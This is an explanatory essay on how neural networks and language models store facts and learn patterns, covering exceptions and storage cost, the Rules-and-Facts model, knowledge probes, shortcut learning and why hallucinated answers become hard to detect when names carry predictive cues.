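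Models that memorised subjects and objects without the shared token between them could not transfer the facts to questions. Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to treat the token and the question as expressions of the same relation. The internal activity they produced became more similar, while the activity for unrelated questions showed no such change. After fine-tuning in English, the model could also retrieve facts when asked in German, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese.

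The models had memorised all 100 facts in the first stage, so these results show transfer to new wording only. A model asked about a 101st invented author would have no stored answer and no pattern from which to infer one.

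## How does one network learn a pattern and store its exceptions?

A network can learn a pattern through features that many keys share, and store exceptions through features that belong to a single key. The linear network in the worked example has both kinds of feature. If one company's value differs from the rest of its region, the company's own input unit can learn to cancel the region's value and add the correct one, while the region unit still predicts the usual value for new companies. Most real categories mix pattern and exceptions in this way, and the exceptions can take up most of the storage space even when they are rare.

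### What exceptions cost

Suppose a register lists 10,000 companies in 100 regions, and one attribute has 100 equally common values. Listing every company's value takes 10,000 × log₂ 100, or about 66,400 bits. If all the companies in a region have the same value, a table with one value per region is enough and takes about 660 bits.

Suppose that 5% of the companies, 500 in all, have a different value from the rest of their region. Marking which companies these are takes log₂ C(10,000, 500), or about 2,860 bits, where C(10,000, 500) is the number of ways to choose 500 companies out of 10,000. Recording which of the 99 other values each of them has takes another 500 × log₂ 99, or about 3,310 bits. The whole record takes about 6,840 bits, 90% of which are for the exceptions.

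| Share of exceptions | Region table (bits) | Marking the exceptions (bits) | Values of the exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 660 | 0 | 0 | 660 |
| 1% | 660 | 800 | 660 | 2,130 |
| 5% | 660 | 2,860 | 3,310 | 6,840 |
| 20% | 660 | 7,210 | 13,260 | 21,140 |
| 50% | 660 | 9,990 | 33,150 | 43,800 |

When 5% of the facts are exceptions, each exception takes about 12 bits to store, nearly twice the 6.6 bits for a value in the plain list, because the 12 bits include marking it as an exception, which the plain list doesn't need. Using the pattern takes far fewer bits for the category as a whole, but more for each fact that breaks the pattern.

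A network that has learned only the region table has a memorisation rate of 95% and a held-out accuracy of about 95%. Storing all the exceptions raises the memorisation rate to 100% but does not improve held-out accuracy, because nothing in a new company's name shows that it is an exception. A network with room for only 5,000 bits can hold the table and about two thirds of the exceptions. Without the table, the same space would hold the values of at most 750 companies.

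These figures describe an ideal code. They leave out whatever a network needs to recognise names and regions, and training may not produce such a compact solution.

### The Rules-and-Facts model

English past tenses follow a pattern with exceptions. "Jump" becomes "jumped", but "go" becomes "went". Linguists have long disagreed about whether rules and exceptions need separate mechanisms. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, calculated when a single simple network can learn the rules and store the exceptions.

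Their training set has n inputs, and each input x is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. With probability 1 − ε, the label comes from a fixed "teacher" rule,

y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d)

where w⋆ is a hidden list of weights. With probability ε, the label is +1 or −1 at random. The learner receives the inputs and labels, but no indication of which labels are random. Half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so the share of true exceptions is ε/2.

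Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The memorisation error is the share of randomly labelled training examples that the trained network gets wrong. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs for which the network's output differs from the rule's. A network that had learned the rule perfectly but stored none of the random labels would have a generalisation error of zero and a memorisation error of 50%.

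A network cannot distinguish the random labels from noise. Arpit and colleagues also trained networks on partly random labels, but they scored the networks on accuracy on new images, so ignoring the noise did not lower a network's score. In the Rules-and-Facts model, a network that ignores the random labels is counted as failing to recall facts.

The simplest learner is linear, with one weight for each input number. With squared error, it can fit every training label only if there are fewer examples than input numbers. Training also includes regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on large weights. A weak penalty lets the learner fit more of the random labels, but this distorts its estimate of the rule. A moderate penalty improves the estimate, but the learner fits fewer random labels. A very strong penalty harms both. With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input number, no value of λ gave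 the linear learner a low error on both the rule and the random labels.

A random-feature learner passes the input through a hidden layer with fixed random weights and trains only the weights from that layer to the output. As the hidden layer grows, the learner can recall more random labels at the same generalisation error. In the limit of infinite width, it becomes kernel regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training inputs.

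### Why the kernel matters

The kernel K(ρ) gives the similarity of two inputs as a function of their overlap ρ. When inputs are long lists of random numbers, any two different ones have an overlap close to 0, while an input's overlap with itself is close to 1. Only two properties of the kernel then affect the errors:

μ₁² = K′(0)

μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The slope μ₁² determines how strongly small overlaps between different inputs count towards their similarity, which lets the learner apply the rule from one input to another. The quantity μ⋆² is extra similarity that an input has only with itself, which lets the learner store a label for that input while barely changing its answers elsewhere. In the linear network, μ₁² corresponds to the region unit and μ⋆² to the company's own unit.

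For squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the best regularisation exactly. Their result is easiest to read as a condition on a sum. The generalisation error is lowest when

μ⋆² + λ = μ₁² [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]

The private similarity μ⋆² and the penalty λ are interchangeable here, because each stops random labels from distorting the rule. But they have opposite effects on recall, since private similarity lets the network store a random label, while the penalty removes part of it.

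With ε = 0.1, the bracket equals 0.94, so a kernel whose μ⋆² is 0.94 times its μ₁² can reach the lowest generalisation error with almost no penalty and still recall every random label. If μ⋆² is smaller, the learner needs a penalty to learn the rule as well as possible, and it fails to recall some random labels. If μ⋆² is larger, the learner can recall every label but learns the rule less well than it could.

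The ratio of μ⋆² to μ₁² is 0.36 for the kernel from ReLU hidden units and 0.09 for the kernel from the error function, another common non-linearity. The ReLU kernel came close to combining full recall with good generalisation, but the error-function kernel did not. With a suitable penalty, both kernels and the linear learner reached the same lowest generalisation error of 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. The choice of kernel therefore hardly affected how well a learner could find the rule when it did not also have to store exceptions, but it determined how many exceptions the learner could store while still finding the rule.

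The hinge loss, which stops penalising an answer once it is correct by a large enough margin, gave a similar trade-off. With this loss, no kernel achieved both the lowest generalisation error and perfect recall.

Kernel methods also learn the rule slowly when some labels are random. With squared error, the generalisation error eventually falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d), so quadrupling the number of examples halves it. With the best possible method, the same increase would cut it to a quarter. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match that rate and still memorise the random labels.

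All of this assumes random inputs, a linear rule and fixed features. Real keys are not random, and networks normally learn their own features.

### Cats, dogs and cars with random labels

Farné and colleagues relaxed these assumptions by building a similar task from CIFAR-10. They labelled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave each car a random label. The networks had to classify new cats and dogs and recall the labels of the training cars. Kernels applied directly to the images showed the same kind of trade-off as in the theory.

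The researchers then trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars. After training, they froze everything except the output layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation to check whether one set of learned features could serve both purposes.

With random, untrained features, the output layer that did best on new cats and dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. Training a two-layer network improved both results, but some of the trade-off remained. In a four-layer network with about as many parameters, the output layer that did best on new cats and dogs also got every car label right.

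The features of the four-layer network thus behaved like the ideal kernel, although the experiment does not show how training produced them or whether depth was the reason. The task was also easier than the one in the theory, because cars look different from cats and dogs and a network can detect from the picture that the rule does not apply. In the register example, an exception looks like any other company in its region, and marking the exceptions takes almost half of the space. Giving random labels to some of the cats and dogs would be a closer test of the theory.

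### When storing rare examples improves guesses

In the Rules-and-Facts model, storing a random label never helps with a new input. By contrast, Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* describes conditions under which a model must store rare examples to achieve good accuracy on new ones. The data must have a long tail, meaning that many rare groups together make up a substantial part of the population.

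Suppose that 2,000 corporate groups each account for one in 10,000 companies, so together they account for 20%. All the companies in a group share an address, which can be predicted only from the group's name. In a training set of 10,000 companies, each group has a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, so about 740 groups will. Those groups account for 7.4% of new companies. A network will predict these new companies' addresses correctly if it has linked each one-off address to the group's name, but not if it has treated such addresses as noise.

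Similarly, in Feldman's general result, each one-off example that a network fails to fit raises its expected error by about the average frequency of the groups that such examples come from. If that average is close to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, failing to fit many one-off examples raises the error substantially. If one-off examples are mostly mistakes in the data, or come from groups so rare that they will hardly ever recur, storing them barely reduces the error.

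New data must also come from the same groups, and the members of each group must share a value that the network could not have inferred from other groups. The network must have no way to distinguish which one-off examples will be useful, or it could store only those. The argument does not account for capacity, so it does not determine what a network should do when it cannot store every one-off example.

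Corporate addresses can meet these conditions, but registration numbers do not. An apparent exception may be the training set's only example of a small pattern. In that case, storing it raises held-out accuracy as well as the memorisation rate.

### When the facts do not fit

If a network cannot store every fact, information theory sets a minimum on its errors. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider N questions, each with one of K answers chosen independently at random. A model learns the answers to M of the questions and can keep B bits of information about them. Its average error over all N questions is at least

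(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K)

The right-hand term covers questions the model never saw, where it can only guess. The left-hand term covers those it did see. Here δ(b) is the lowest possible error rate with b bits per fact, which is the solution of

b = log₂ K − h(δ) − δ log₂(K − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

With 100 possible answers, perfect recall takes 6.64 bits per fact. With half as many bits, even the best code gives the wrong answer for at least 36% of the facts it has seen, purely because it lacks space.

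The bound does not count the storage needed to record which questions the model has seen. That record would take another log₂ C(N, M) bits, calculated in the same way as the bits needed to mark the exceptions in the register.

Wang and colleagues also treat the case in which each stored answer settles c different questions. In the region table, c = 100, since one value answers the question for 100 companies. They assume the derived answers always follow, so this version of the bound describes a category without exceptions. A mixed category needs space for both the table and the exceptions.

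They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, on invented facts with ten possible answers. They trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to control how much the model could store. Errors on the training facts rose as the number of facts grew, but larger adapters could take more facts before errors rose. Adapter size is only a rough stand-in for B, because nobody knows how many bits an adapter can hold in practice.

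### A shared budget for structure and facts

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, describe how general structure and random facts compete for space. If W is the network's parameters, Θ the structure in its training data and R a set of random facts, then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; Θ, R) − I(W; Θ)

If the facts are independent of the structure and a network's total information is limited, the information it holds about the facts is at most that total minus the information it holds about the structure.

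Learning a pattern can save memory even under the inequality. In the register, the region table uses 660 bits of the budget and removes the need for almost 60,000. A pattern reduces the room only for facts that it does not predict, as when a model's knowledge of grammar leaves less room for registration numbers.

Guo and Li argue that training also prioritises structure, as Gu and colleagues' theory predicts. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was right about 40% of the time on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters was almost always wrong about those people, although its sentences were grammatical.

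The main theorem in Guo and Li's paper concerns the kind of error a full memory makes. A model assigns a confidence to each plausible claim, and only a tiny, random fraction of the claims are true. Training penalises low confidence in true claims and high confidence in false ones, using the logarithmic loss. Guo and Li prove that the most economical solution gives all true claims the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero and the rest exactly the same confidence as the true ones. If q is the share of false claims that receive the high confidence, the memory needed is

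log₂(1/q) bits per true claim

With 10 bits per claim, q is 1/1,024. For four-digit registration numbers, about ten false numbers per company would therefore look as convincing as the true one. Any confidence threshold that rejected them would also reject the true number.

Guo and Li tested this with small transformers that learned 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks did give some false strings as much confidence as the true ones, and they used about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. The researchers also fine-tuned a pretrained model with two billion parameters on 10,000 identifiers. It used 14–22% more than the minimum, whether the identifiers were random digits or real book numbers (ISBNs).

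The opening digits of an ISBN indicate its publisher, but the false ISBNs in the test followed the same pattern, so knowing it did not help the model pick out the real ones.

The theorem assumes that the true claims have no pattern and that the model treats every unlearned claim as false. It applies directly to models that judge claims, and only indirectly to models that write answers.

### Facts without a pattern in large models

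If a network can save space by learning rules but not by learning patternless facts, better training should help small models more with rules than with facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides evidence on this from large language models. The results below come from a revised version of the paper, which first appeared in April 2026.

Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts that are hard to infer from others, such as when a museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. General knowledge can still narrow the answers. For example, knowing roughly when institutions were founded leaves about 500 candidate years for a museum's opening, but picking the right one takes about 9 bits of information.

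Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty using six reference models of increasing size. The smallest model that could answer a question determines its level, and the hardest level consists of questions that none of the models could answer. Li dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a larger model failed where a smaller one succeeded.

Li then tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted the line

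A = a · log₁₀ N + b

where A is accuracy, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. This is slower than the growth in capacity, which earlier experiments found to be proportional to size. Li's explanation is that a larger model has to reach ever rarer facts, and these appear too seldom in text for a smaller model to learn them.

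Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across 30 models tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. This difference fits the bit calculation, because better training can find shorter rules for problems that have them but can't shorten a list of unrelated dates.

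### Objections to the probes

Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the size of models whose developers do not disclose it. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two problems with these estimates. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, but the code set negative scores for any difficulty level to zero, which raised the scores of small models. This made the line too flat, so a high score implied too large a model. About a tenth of the questions were also ambiguous or had incorrect reference answers. Correcting both problems substantially reduced the estimates for the largest models.

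In the revised version, Li scores models only by their share of correct answers and excludes 89 faulty questions. Scores are still related to model size, but estimates of individual models' sizes are still imprecise. For example, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

A more basic problem is that Li chose questions that large reference models answer and small ones miss, which builds part of the relation between size and score into the test. Li checked that the line predicts the size of models left out of the fit, but this does not undo the selection. SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, offers better support, though only for ten models. Across those models, size explained 90% of the variation in published SimpleQA scores, compared with 99% for Li's questions. Selection may account for some of the difference.

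The models also differ in more than size. Li assumes they had broadly similar training, but larger models may have seen each fact more often. Some models also refuse to answer when they are unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions at the fifth level, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%, so Sonnet 4's lower score need not mean that it had stored less.

Readers of Sturb and LawrenceC's post also worried that the method may increasingly underestimate model size if developers see little commercial value in training on very rare facts. The results are good evidence that larger models recall more patternless facts, but they do not measure how many bits any model has stored.

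### Where exceptions are stored

Much of the evidence suggests that transformers store facts in their feed-forward layers. These layers process each token separately, while attention layers carry information between tokens. Li cites work showing that feed-forward layers behave like a lookup table, in which a hidden unit becomes active for certain input patterns and then contributes to the output in a particular way. Researchers have linked individual units to particular facts and changed a model's answers by editing the weights.

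Li's results also suggest that models spread facts widely across these layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the feed-forward blocks (the "experts") process each token. Total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in these models' factual accuracy, while the number of parameters active for each token explained 41%.

This evidence concerns facts in general and does not show that networks store exceptions separately from patterns. In Farné and colleagues' image experiment, a single output layer could produce both the rule-based and the random labels from the same features. They do not establish whether larger networks use different components for the two.

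For company facts, researchers could find the hidden units that matter most for one exception, switch them off, and check the network's answer. If the answer changed to the region's usual value, the network would have stored the exception as a correction to the pattern. If it changed to something unrelated, the network would probably have stored the whole value separately.

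## How does shortcut learning explain the pattern?

In shortcut learning, a network learns a cue such as a place name early because the cue is easy to detect and fits many training facts. The network can then use the cue to answer well for new companies that resemble the training companies. But the cue also removes most of the training error for the companies it fits, leaving little from which the network could learn anything else about them. Researchers developed this theory to explain failures, so Lu and colleagues' use of it to explain a success seems at first to be a contradiction.

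### Rules that pass one test and fail another

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the argument, mentions networks that predict hiring decisions from résumés but favour men. If the employers in the training data also favoured men, a rule that favours men will predict more of their decisions correctly but do badly at finding the best candidates.

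Learning such rules differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well only on its training data. The difference shows in a register like the one in the previous section, where each of 100 regions has a usual value and 5% of companies are exceptions. Suppose researchers also test the network on a changed register, in which half of the companies are exceptions.

| Rule | Training companies | New companies, same register | New companies, changed register |
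|---|---|---|---|
| A list of the training companies' values | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| The usual value for the region in the name | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| The usual value, plus a list of known exceptions | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| The value at the company's actual address | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Relying on the list alone is overfitting, and relying on the regional rule is a shortcut. Only the address gives the right value in every case, but a network that is given just company names cannot use it, so the regional rule is the best one available to that network.

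### Early cues leave little error behind

A feature can predict a value well and still be hard for a network to use. In an earlier example, the sum of a name's letters determined the value exactly, yet a network might never learn this. A feature's availability is how easily a network can extract it. When two features predict a value equally well, the network relies mostly on the more available one.

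A small calculation shows why. Suppose that the names of all the companies in a region contain both a city and a district, and that either word is enough to predict the value. The city produces an input of strength 3 and the district an input of strength 1. In a linear network with one layer of weights, the output is

ŷ = 3w₁ + w₂

and the correct output is 1. Training with squared error changes the weights at rates proportional to

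3(1 − ŷ) for the city and (1 − ŷ) for the district

Both weights start at zero, so the city's weight is always three times the district's. When the output reaches 1, the city supplies 90% of it and the district 10%. The error is then zero, so both weights stop changing. A new company whose name contains only the district gets an output of 0.1, although the district would have supplied the whole output if the training names had not contained the city.

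The imbalance is greater if each word has its own hidden unit, because a connection then grows in proportion to its current strength. If both connections start at a strength of 0.001, the district ends up supplying only 0.7% of the output. This effect is called gradient starvation because the gradient, the signal that changes the weights, runs out before the weaker feature has developed. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient never quite reaches zero, but the weaker feature develops more and more slowly.

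Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found a similar effect when they taught pretrained language models new facts. They invented 20 pairs of facts, each giving a country's capital and the animal that capital is famous for. One training text stated each fact plainly in ten different wordings. The other connected the two names only indirectly. For example, it assigned colours to three cities and then gave the colour of the country's capital, so the right city appeared with the country no more often than the wrong ones.

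After training on the plain statements, the models had learned mainly which words occur together. They gave the right city almost the same probability after "the capital is" as after "the capital is not". The table gives results for LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
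| Plain statements, with upper layers reset and retrained | 100% | 71.3% | 51.2% |
| Indirect text | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

A two-step question might ask which animal the capital of a given country is famous for. The model with 70 billion parameters did no better on these questions after training on plain statements, scoring 35.0%, but it scored 91.2% after training on indirect text.

The middle row is the most direct evidence of starvation. Zhang and colleagues found that word co-occurrence depended mainly on the middle layers of the network, while performance on reasoning tasks depended on the lowest third. They therefore trained a model on the plain statements, reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their original state, and trained it again on the same text. The reset brought back the error, and the lower layers could keep learning. Training only the lower layers from the start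 did not help, presumably because those layers then learned the co-occurrences themselves.

The advantage of the indirect text is harder to interpret, because that text also gives the model practice in combining statements. The questions all concerned countries and cities from the training text, so the experiment measures how well a model can use a stored fact, not how well it predicts facts about unseen keys.

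### From cue to guess

In the register with 5% exceptions, a typical region has 95 regular companies and five exceptions. At the start of training, the model gives each of the 100 possible values a probability p of about 1%, so the push towards the right value is proportional to 1 − p, or about 0.99, for every company. The 95 regular companies all strengthen the link between the region's name and its usual value, and no other feature of their names is reinforced as consistently.

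The network soon gives the usual value a probability of about 95% for any company in the region. This one link between the region and the usual value fits 95 training facts, which explains the high memorisation rate. It also explains the held-out accuracy, because it works just as well for a new company with the region in its name.

The push for each regular company has now fallen to 0.05. The push towards an exception's own value is still almost 1, because the network divides the remaining 5% of probability among 99 other values, which gives each about 0.05%. Each exception therefore has about 20 times as much influence on further training as a regular company. A network with spare capacity will tend to store the exceptions individually, while it learns little about the regular companies beyond their region.

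For a new company that is an exception, the network gives the region's usual value with 95% confidence. It is equally confident about new companies for which that value is right, so its confidence does not reveal the mistake.

### Name-based guesses in BERT

Early evidence that language models use such cues comes from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze argued in 2020 that BERT's factual knowledge looked better than it was because many answers are easy to guess from names. For instance, a model can guess that Enrico Fermi was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian.

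Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how much simple word counts influenced 32 models of the BERT type. They could not retrain so many models on altered text, so they compared cases within the existing data. For each subject, such as Barack Obama, they took the answer that most often shared a sentence with it in the training text and the next most common answer. They then measured how much likelier a model was to predict an answer because it was the most common one, using the formula

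P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Here X is whether the answer is the term that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model predicts it, and z is how often the subject and answer appear together, sorted into five ranges. Averaging over z separates the effect of being the most frequent term from the effect of the count itself. Some prompts had a changed meaning, such as "Paris is not the capital of", and a model that used the whole sentence should have given a different answer to them.

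| Feature of the training text | BERT-base | Average of 25 retrained BERTs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer most common with the subject | 18.5 points | 17.8 points |
| Answer most common with the prompt's wording | 12.4 points | 9.1 points |
| Exact sentence appeared in the text | 3.0 points | 3.7 points |

So having seen the exact sentence mattered least. The effect of the subject was close to zero in models with random parameters, as expected if the effect comes from the training text. It was also much smaller, at 5.8 points, in a RoBERTa model that the researchers trained themselves, where the prompt's wording mattered more than the subject.

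The effect of the subject varied widely between relations. It was about 58 points for a product's manufacturer and for "capital of", but only 2 points for a person's place of birth. Zhong, Friedman and Chen could also predict many manufacturers from words in the product's name. The low figure for birthplaces does not rule out guesses based on an Italian-sounding name, as with Fermi, because Elazar and colleagues counted only how often whole names appeared with a place.

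The estimates also assume that the analysis accounts for everything that affects both the word counts and the predictions, which nobody can verify from the data alone.

### Surnames that predict facts

In November 2025, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reported an experiment that varied the strength of a cue directly. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and the employer's city. Each surname had a value assigned to it. With probability ρ, a person received the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise they received one at random. If there are K possible values, the surname therefore predicts the right one with probability

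ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

For example, with ρ = 0.9 and 100 possible cities, a guess from the surname is right 90.1% of the time, but with ρ = 0 it is no better than chance.

The models resembled GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers trained them on profiles of 10,000 of the people, with 50 wordings for each, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of those people. To train the models to answer "I don't know", they added questions about people who were not in the profiles. They then tested each model on 5,000 people who were in the profiles and 5,000 who were not. The two groups had similar names, so names alone could not distinguish them.

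As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly and refused fewer questions about unknown people. The effect was no weaker in larger models, across sizes from 100 million to a billion parameters.

Accuracy fell even though a stronger cue should make the facts easier to memorise. In a medium-sized model, nearly all of the lost accuracy came from refusing questions, and the model hardly ever gave a wrong answer about a known person. The result therefore does not show that correlation harms memorisation. With a strong cue, the models wrongly refused some questions and answered others that they should have refused.

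Gradient starvation would account for both errors. If the network can already predict a person's birth city from the surname, training does little to link the city to that person's full name. The network then has less information to distinguish known people from unknown ones. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could by measuring how much a model's answer about a known person depends on the first and middle names.

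The researchers also tried to detect invented answers automatically. They took 2,000 people from the training profiles, created 2,000 non-existent ones by changing the middle names, and asked the model for each person's birthplace. They tested five detection methods, which used either the probabilities the model assigned to its words or the activity inside the network. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen invented answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

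Some methods worked well at ρ = 0, but their scores fell sharply as ρ increased, and most were of little use at 0.9. At that level, the models usually answered questions about non-existent people with the city assigned to their surname. The same decline occurred in SmolLM2, a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters, after it learned the invented profiles alongside ordinary web text. Detection also worsened when the cue was the wording of the question instead of a surname.

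### Why confidence does not reveal the guess

A mathematical model explains why detection fails. The inputs are random points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1. In one region, which covers a share ρ of the inputs, a cue predicts the label correctly 99% of the time. Everywhere else the labels are random. The best possible prediction for a new input therefore has magnitude 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 where the cue applies, and 0 elsewhere.

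The detector accepts an answer if the size of the output exceeds a threshold, and otherwise treats it as invented. Ideally, it would accept every training fact and reject every new one. Wang and colleagues considered three versions of kernel regression, the similarity-based method that Farné and colleagues also studied.

| Version of kernel regression | Training facts with random labels | New facts where the cue applies |
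|---|---|---|
| Penalises complicated solutions | Output near 0, rejected | Output near 0.98 in size, accepted |
| Treats only near-identical inputs as similar | Recalled, accepted | Output 0, rejected |
| Fits all training labels and still generalises | Recalled, accepted | Output near 0.98 in size, accepted |

Only the learner in the middle row makes perfect detection possible, and it cannot generalise at all. The learner in the last row most resembles a good language model. It can fit random labels without worsening its general predictions if its kernel has a narrow spike, much like the private similarity in the Rules-and-Facts model. Storing those labels does not make the network less confident about new inputs with a strong cue.

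If a detector separates known from new facts perfectly where there is no cue, but cannot do better than chance on new facts where there is one, its AUROC is

(1 − ρ) + ρ/2 = 1 − ρ/2

This value falls from 1 without a cue to 0.55 at ρ = 0.9. Wang and colleagues trained small neural networks on this kind of data and found a similar steady decline.

The proof covers only thresholds below 0.98. A learner that fits every label gives outputs of magnitude exactly 1 for training facts, so a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate them from new facts. But the gap shrinks as the cue becomes more reliable. If the cue were right 99.99% of the time, the outputs for training facts and new facts would differ in magnitude by only 0.0002, and real networks do not reproduce their training labels that precisely.

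### Cues in larger models

Nobody controls ρ in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues used a substitute when they tested larger models. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models each SimpleQA question ten times. For the most frequent answer, they calculated how strongly the names in the question and the answer were associated on Wikipedia, by dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention at least one.

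The models gave more consistent answers and rated their own confidence higher when the association was stronger. For the two open models, the researchers also tested detection methods like those in the surname experiment. These methods became worse at finding errors as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest associations.

In one example, the model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. "Computer scientist" was about eight times as strongly associated with the wrong society as with the right one. Such examples fit the surname experiment, but they are weaker evidence, because names that often appear together may differ from other names in many ways. For example,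 the training data may contain more text about them.

The language of a question may also act as a cue. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked models which country people, places and festivals belong to. LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters was wrong 4.6% of the time when the question was in the language associated with the right country, and 25.8% otherwise. They conclude that models store facts separately by language. However, a model that answered "Nepal" to every question in Nepali would get all the Nepali questions about Nepal right, so guessing could explain part of the difference.

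### Fame or a particular association?

Models may simply favour famous names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one out. The models had to choose the right name without searching the web. Four model families, each tested with less and more reasoning, chose wrongly between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time.

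Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. Each model also answered two separate questions about the decisive fact, one for each scientist. Depending on the model, both answers were right in 36–80% of the cases where it had chosen the wrong scientist. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, most of the models made no errors.

The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, judged by Wikipedia page views, article length and links. Every model made fewer errors on these questions than on the rest, whereas a bias towards famous names would have led to more. GPT-5.2, with more reasoning, was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous, and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Models have probably learned more about famous scientists, which would make those scientists easier to rule out.

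Hu and colleagues infer that the errors come from specific associations, such as the link between a person and an institution, award or field. In their theory, a model gives the wrong answer when that answer's association was sufficiently more common in the training data than the right one's. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the prompt's details do not change the balance between the two. They also could not inspect the models' training data, so they did not measure how common any association was. Their results are stronger evidence against a general preference for fame than for any particular alternative.

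The theory of cues requires specific associations, since a well-known company name would not help a network predict a longitude the way a place name does.

### How easy cues can generalise both well and badly

Lu and colleagues' result is compatible with the shortcut literature, in which easily learned rules generalise badly, because the two use different tests. Lu and colleagues took their unseen companies from the same register as the training companies, so place names were equally reliable cues for both groups. Tests for shortcuts use data in which the cue is less reliable or points to the wrong answer. The regional rule in the earlier table scores 95% on the first kind of test and 50% on the second, with the same network.

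The surname experiment also differs because its unknown people had the same kinds of names as the known ones. If they had come from the same population, guesses from their surnames would have been right about 90% of the time at ρ = 0.9. Those guesses would have counted as successes in a measure of held-out accuracy, but Wang and colleagues counted them as failures because they wanted the model to respond that the person was unknown.

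The right standard depends on whether the fact was in the training data. Elazar and colleagues argue that a model has failed if it infers a birthplace from an Italian-sounding name when its training text stated the birthplace. If the text never gave the birthplace, an educated guess is the best a model can do. Such a guess is useful for estimating a missing longitude in a table, but harmful if a reader takes it for a recorded fact.

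Researchers could connect the two findings directly by testing Lu and colleagues' models on unseen companies with misleading names, such as firms registered in Beijing with "Zhangjiajie" in their names. If the shortcut explanation is right, accuracy on longitudes would fall almost to zero for these companies. Accuracy on status should hardly change, if the models guess the most common value whatever the company's name. Accuracy on credit numbers would stay near zero, because the models could not guess them before either. The order of the categories could then be quite different from that in Lu and colleagues' chart, even though the models' memorisation rates would be the same.

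## Where does the shortcut explanation fall short?

The shortcut explanation works well for facts with an easily detected cue, such as the longitude of a company whose name includes a place. It works less well as a general account of which facts networks memorise and which they guess. Networks sometimes fail to use a strong dependence in their training data, and sometimes learn a rule for which no single input is a cue. The word "shortcut" is also a poor fit for many facts.

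### A shortcut compared with what?

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its failure under harder conditions, which implies that a better rule would have succeeded. No such rule exists for a registration number. For a longitude, a place name in a company's name is legitimate evidence, and a person who knew only that name would use it too. "Predictive cue" is more accurate than "shortcut" and does not imply a fault. Lu and colleagues refer to correlation when they cite Geirhos and colleagues, and none of their results depends on calling the cue a shortcut.

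The best defence of the shortcut label is that it adds two predictions. A network that relies on a shortcut should fail when the cue no longer predicts the value, and it should learn less about other features that predict the value.

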